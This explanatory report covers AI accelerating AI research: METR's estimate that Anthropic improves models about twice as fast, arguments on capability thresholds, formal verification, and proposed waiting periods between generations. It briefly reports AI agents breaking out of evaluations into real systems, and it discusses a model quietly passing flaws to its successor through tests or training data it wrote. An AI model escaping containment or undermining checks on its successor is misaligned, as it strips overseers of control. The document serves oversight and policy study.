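The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains that Claude writes much of this code while the engineer directs and reviews, and that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI's measure has the same weakness. Its research agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, but Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, notes that this measures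 running time, not discoveries.

These numbers matter for safety because human review is one of the checks in the development process. An engineer who merges eight times as much code but spends the same total time reviewing it has an eighth as much time for each line. The company can have a model review the code instead, but then the current model helps evaluate the changes that produce its successor.

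### An outside estimate of the acceleration

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure whether this activity produces better models sooner. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

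METR's main measure was an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor was 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

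METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) adds that METR has close ties to the industry and that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Salvaggio calls the assessment "commissioned", though METR took no payment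 for it. The published scores are fair evidence that progress on benchmarks has sped up, but the 80% figure is much weaker evidence about the cause.

Access to the internal models revealed something that tests of released models would have missed. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are compatible with one sudden jump and no lasting change of pace, but thinks the internal models rule this out.

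Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra works at METR but not on this assessment. The argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If each used to contribute half and computing power keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for a factor between 2 and 3.
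2. Better methods come from researchers' work and from experiments, which need computing power. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of the work, so the work must increase by the square of that factor, to between 4 and 9 times.
3. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the pace takes still more, perhaps 10 times.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain, but Anthropic staff informally report a similar speed-up of about 12 times. With a speed-up of 10 times, researchers would do twenty weeks of work in two, so each safety review held at a fixed interval would have to cover far more work.

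### Why each new model needs fresh evidence

If a company argues that a model is safe because it lacks some dangerous ability, the argument also covers weaker models, but not a stronger one the company builds later. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that neither that report nor the review applied to the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

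Anthropic had tried a broader claim in 2025, when it applied its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to future models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). This resembles the FDA's change control plans, except that those plans still require the manufacturer to test every version. Without new tests, the approach works only if the limits of the scope cover whatever makes a model dangerous, and training can change a model in ways its developers did not plan.

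Old tests also become less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The current model may also have written some of the tests or training data for its successor, so its tests could miss a flaw it has passed on, much like the missing security check in Roesner and Kohno's experiments. The test environment may not be isolated either. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, recalls that AI agents broke out of evaluations and reached real systems in the summer of 2026.

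### A proposal for guarantees in advance

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes the most ambitious alternative to testing each model. Its framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The proof may instead establish only an upper limit on the probability of harm.

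The proof about Bresolin's thermostat already has this form. The two temperature equations are the world model, the range from 15 to 25 degrees is the specification, and the argument about the thresholds is the proof. In principle, a company could keep the same world model and specification and require every new AI model to pass the verifier. Undecidability does not rule this out, because the verifier can reject any model it cannot prove safe. However, a more capable successor may find ways to affect the world that the world model leaves out.

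Critics' first objection is that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that its landing software was free of certain internal faults. The proof did not cover the descent, the weather or a defective transistor. About half of all missions to Mars have failed. By one estimate, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would still leave the other four fifths.

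A second objection is that the most serious dangers are too complicated to model. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting what a virus made from it would do in a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes.

Even a perfect model would need data about the starting state. In 2024, scientists finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes.

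Supporters reply that a guarantee can be useful without being as broad as these objections assume. It could be a proof that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain known pathogens, or that AI chips stop working after a set time or outside a set place. The synthesiser only has to compare each order with a list, which doesn't require simulating a body. A world model can also be deliberately cautious. The thermostat proof, for example, needs only an upper limit on the relay's delay, not its exact value.

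This reply works for machines with a few dangerous outputs that people can list, though the synthesiser's guarantee would not cover a new pathogen missing from the list. It is less useful for the research loop, where the danger may be an ordinary-looking change to training code. Critics also doubted that AI would help with the modelling in time. AI has since become much better at mathematics, which makes proofs easier to find but does not supply missing measurements of the world.

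### How large a neural network engineers can verify

Engineers can also try to prove that the neural network itself has a certain property. A verification tool takes a range of inputs, such as every image whose pixels differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount. It works through the network layer by layer and calculates limits on what each unit can output. If the final limits are too loose to show whether the property holds, the tool divides the problem into cases. Many units can be either on or off, and each one can double the number of cases.

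The proofs therefore cover either small networks or small ranges of inputs. A standard example of a small network has 300 units and advises an aircraft how to avoid collisions. Tools have proved that, within certain ranges of distance and speed, such a network never reports "no conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. By 2025, the test sets for VNN-COMP, an annual competition for these tools, also included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the properties to be proved for it concerned small changes to the pixels of particular images.

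Qwen2.5-7B, the language model in Scrivens's experiment, is about 55 times as large as that classifier, and companies use much larger models. Defining what to prove may be harder than dealing with size. "The label stays the same" is easy to write as a formula about the network's outputs, but nobody knows how to write one for "this code does not weaken the next model's safeguards". The calculated limits also depend on the network's weights, so a company would generally have to repeat the proof after each round of training.

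### Thresholds and outside reviewers

Instead of using proofs, companies test models before release and set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability or progress at which they are supposed to take stronger precautions. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for research that AI has "dramatically accelerated". According to Cotra, the company meets this threshold when overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research is plausibly the reason.

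In August 2026, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed it. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

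Part of this dispute is about the burden of proof. METR's main estimate of the factor is 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If Anthropic has to act only once the evidence shows a factor above 2, it can wait until the bottom of the interval passes 2. If it has to act unless the evidence shows a factor below 2, it should have acted already. A gate that is meant to be sound needs the second rule, because under that rule uncertainty counts against going ahead.

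METR's reviews show that outsiders can find weaknesses in a company's argument. METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. One reason was that the report's argument left out the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation, and METR found evidence of such an acceleration in the autumn. But these reviews are advisory, and Anthropic chose how much of the evidence to publish.

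There is also no settled way to decide where to set a threshold. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first piece in a series from the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy organisation, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that researchers lack clear frameworks for thinking about its likely outcomes. "Twice as fast" may be a sensible warning sign, but without such a framework nobody can convert it into a probability of harm, so there is no equivalent here of the risk budgets in Wu and colleagues' gates.

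### A wait between generations

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow down so that risk prevention can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines possible legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the details. A company that trains a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend that period. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

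Such a wait can be useful even if it hardly slows progress, as long as it gives evaluators enough time. Designing tests for new abilities and working out why a model failed take longer than running the tests. If each task takes an hour, about 900 copies of a model can finish the 300,000 tasks needed to check for one-in-100,000 catastrophes in 14 days. METR's stay at Anthropic lasted 78 days, and 113 days passed between 15 July and the publication of METR's verdict on the models of that date. Those studies covered more than one model, but the comparison suggests that 14 days is too short for an outside assessment that starts from nothing, and that even 90 might be tight. Evaluators could start before training ends if they already worked inside the company, as Amodei also proposes.

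However, the wait has no force if the company may use the model on day 61 whatever the tests have shown. It needs something like the government power to block dangerous models that Amodei's outline also includes. The word "significantly" is another weakness, because a company could improve its model in many steps, each too small to trigger the wait. Small losses add up in the same way in medical software.

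Critics mostly object that the delay is too short. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effects:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait for every improvement | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait for every improvement | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from one model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Anthropic also postponed a training run by six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals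 training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Under Lifland's model, the effect is only two or three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even over the six further generations Häggström optimistically assumes, the waits would total only 84 days. Lifland is more positive, because a short wait lets a company practise the technique, but would prefer longer waits, limits on the computing power companies spend on AI research, and a pause as soon as possible.

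The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start the test period only when the company releases the model to the public. According to *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026), he reasons that using a model to build its successor is riskier than releasing it, so a company that does not dare to release a model should not use it to build the next one. Release would also produce more varied evidence than a company's own tests. But the public would then be exposed to any harm the model causes during the test, and ordinary users would be unlikely to notice a model that behaved badly only when it worked on its successor.

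Whether a company is willing to wait also depends on its rivals. Conitzer analyses the decision to start recursive self-improvement as a game in which another party faces the same choice. Suppose, for example, that each company that starts has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster for everyone. Starting raises the total risk from 0 to 10% if the rival holds back, and from 10% to 19% if the rival has already started. A company that would not accept 10 points of risk to get ahead might still accept 9 points to avoid falling behind. Two such companies would both hold back if each trusted the other to do so, and both would start if neither did.

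A law that made two rival American companies wait would solve this problem between them, but not between countries. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, and he favours combining coordination with China with export controls. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.
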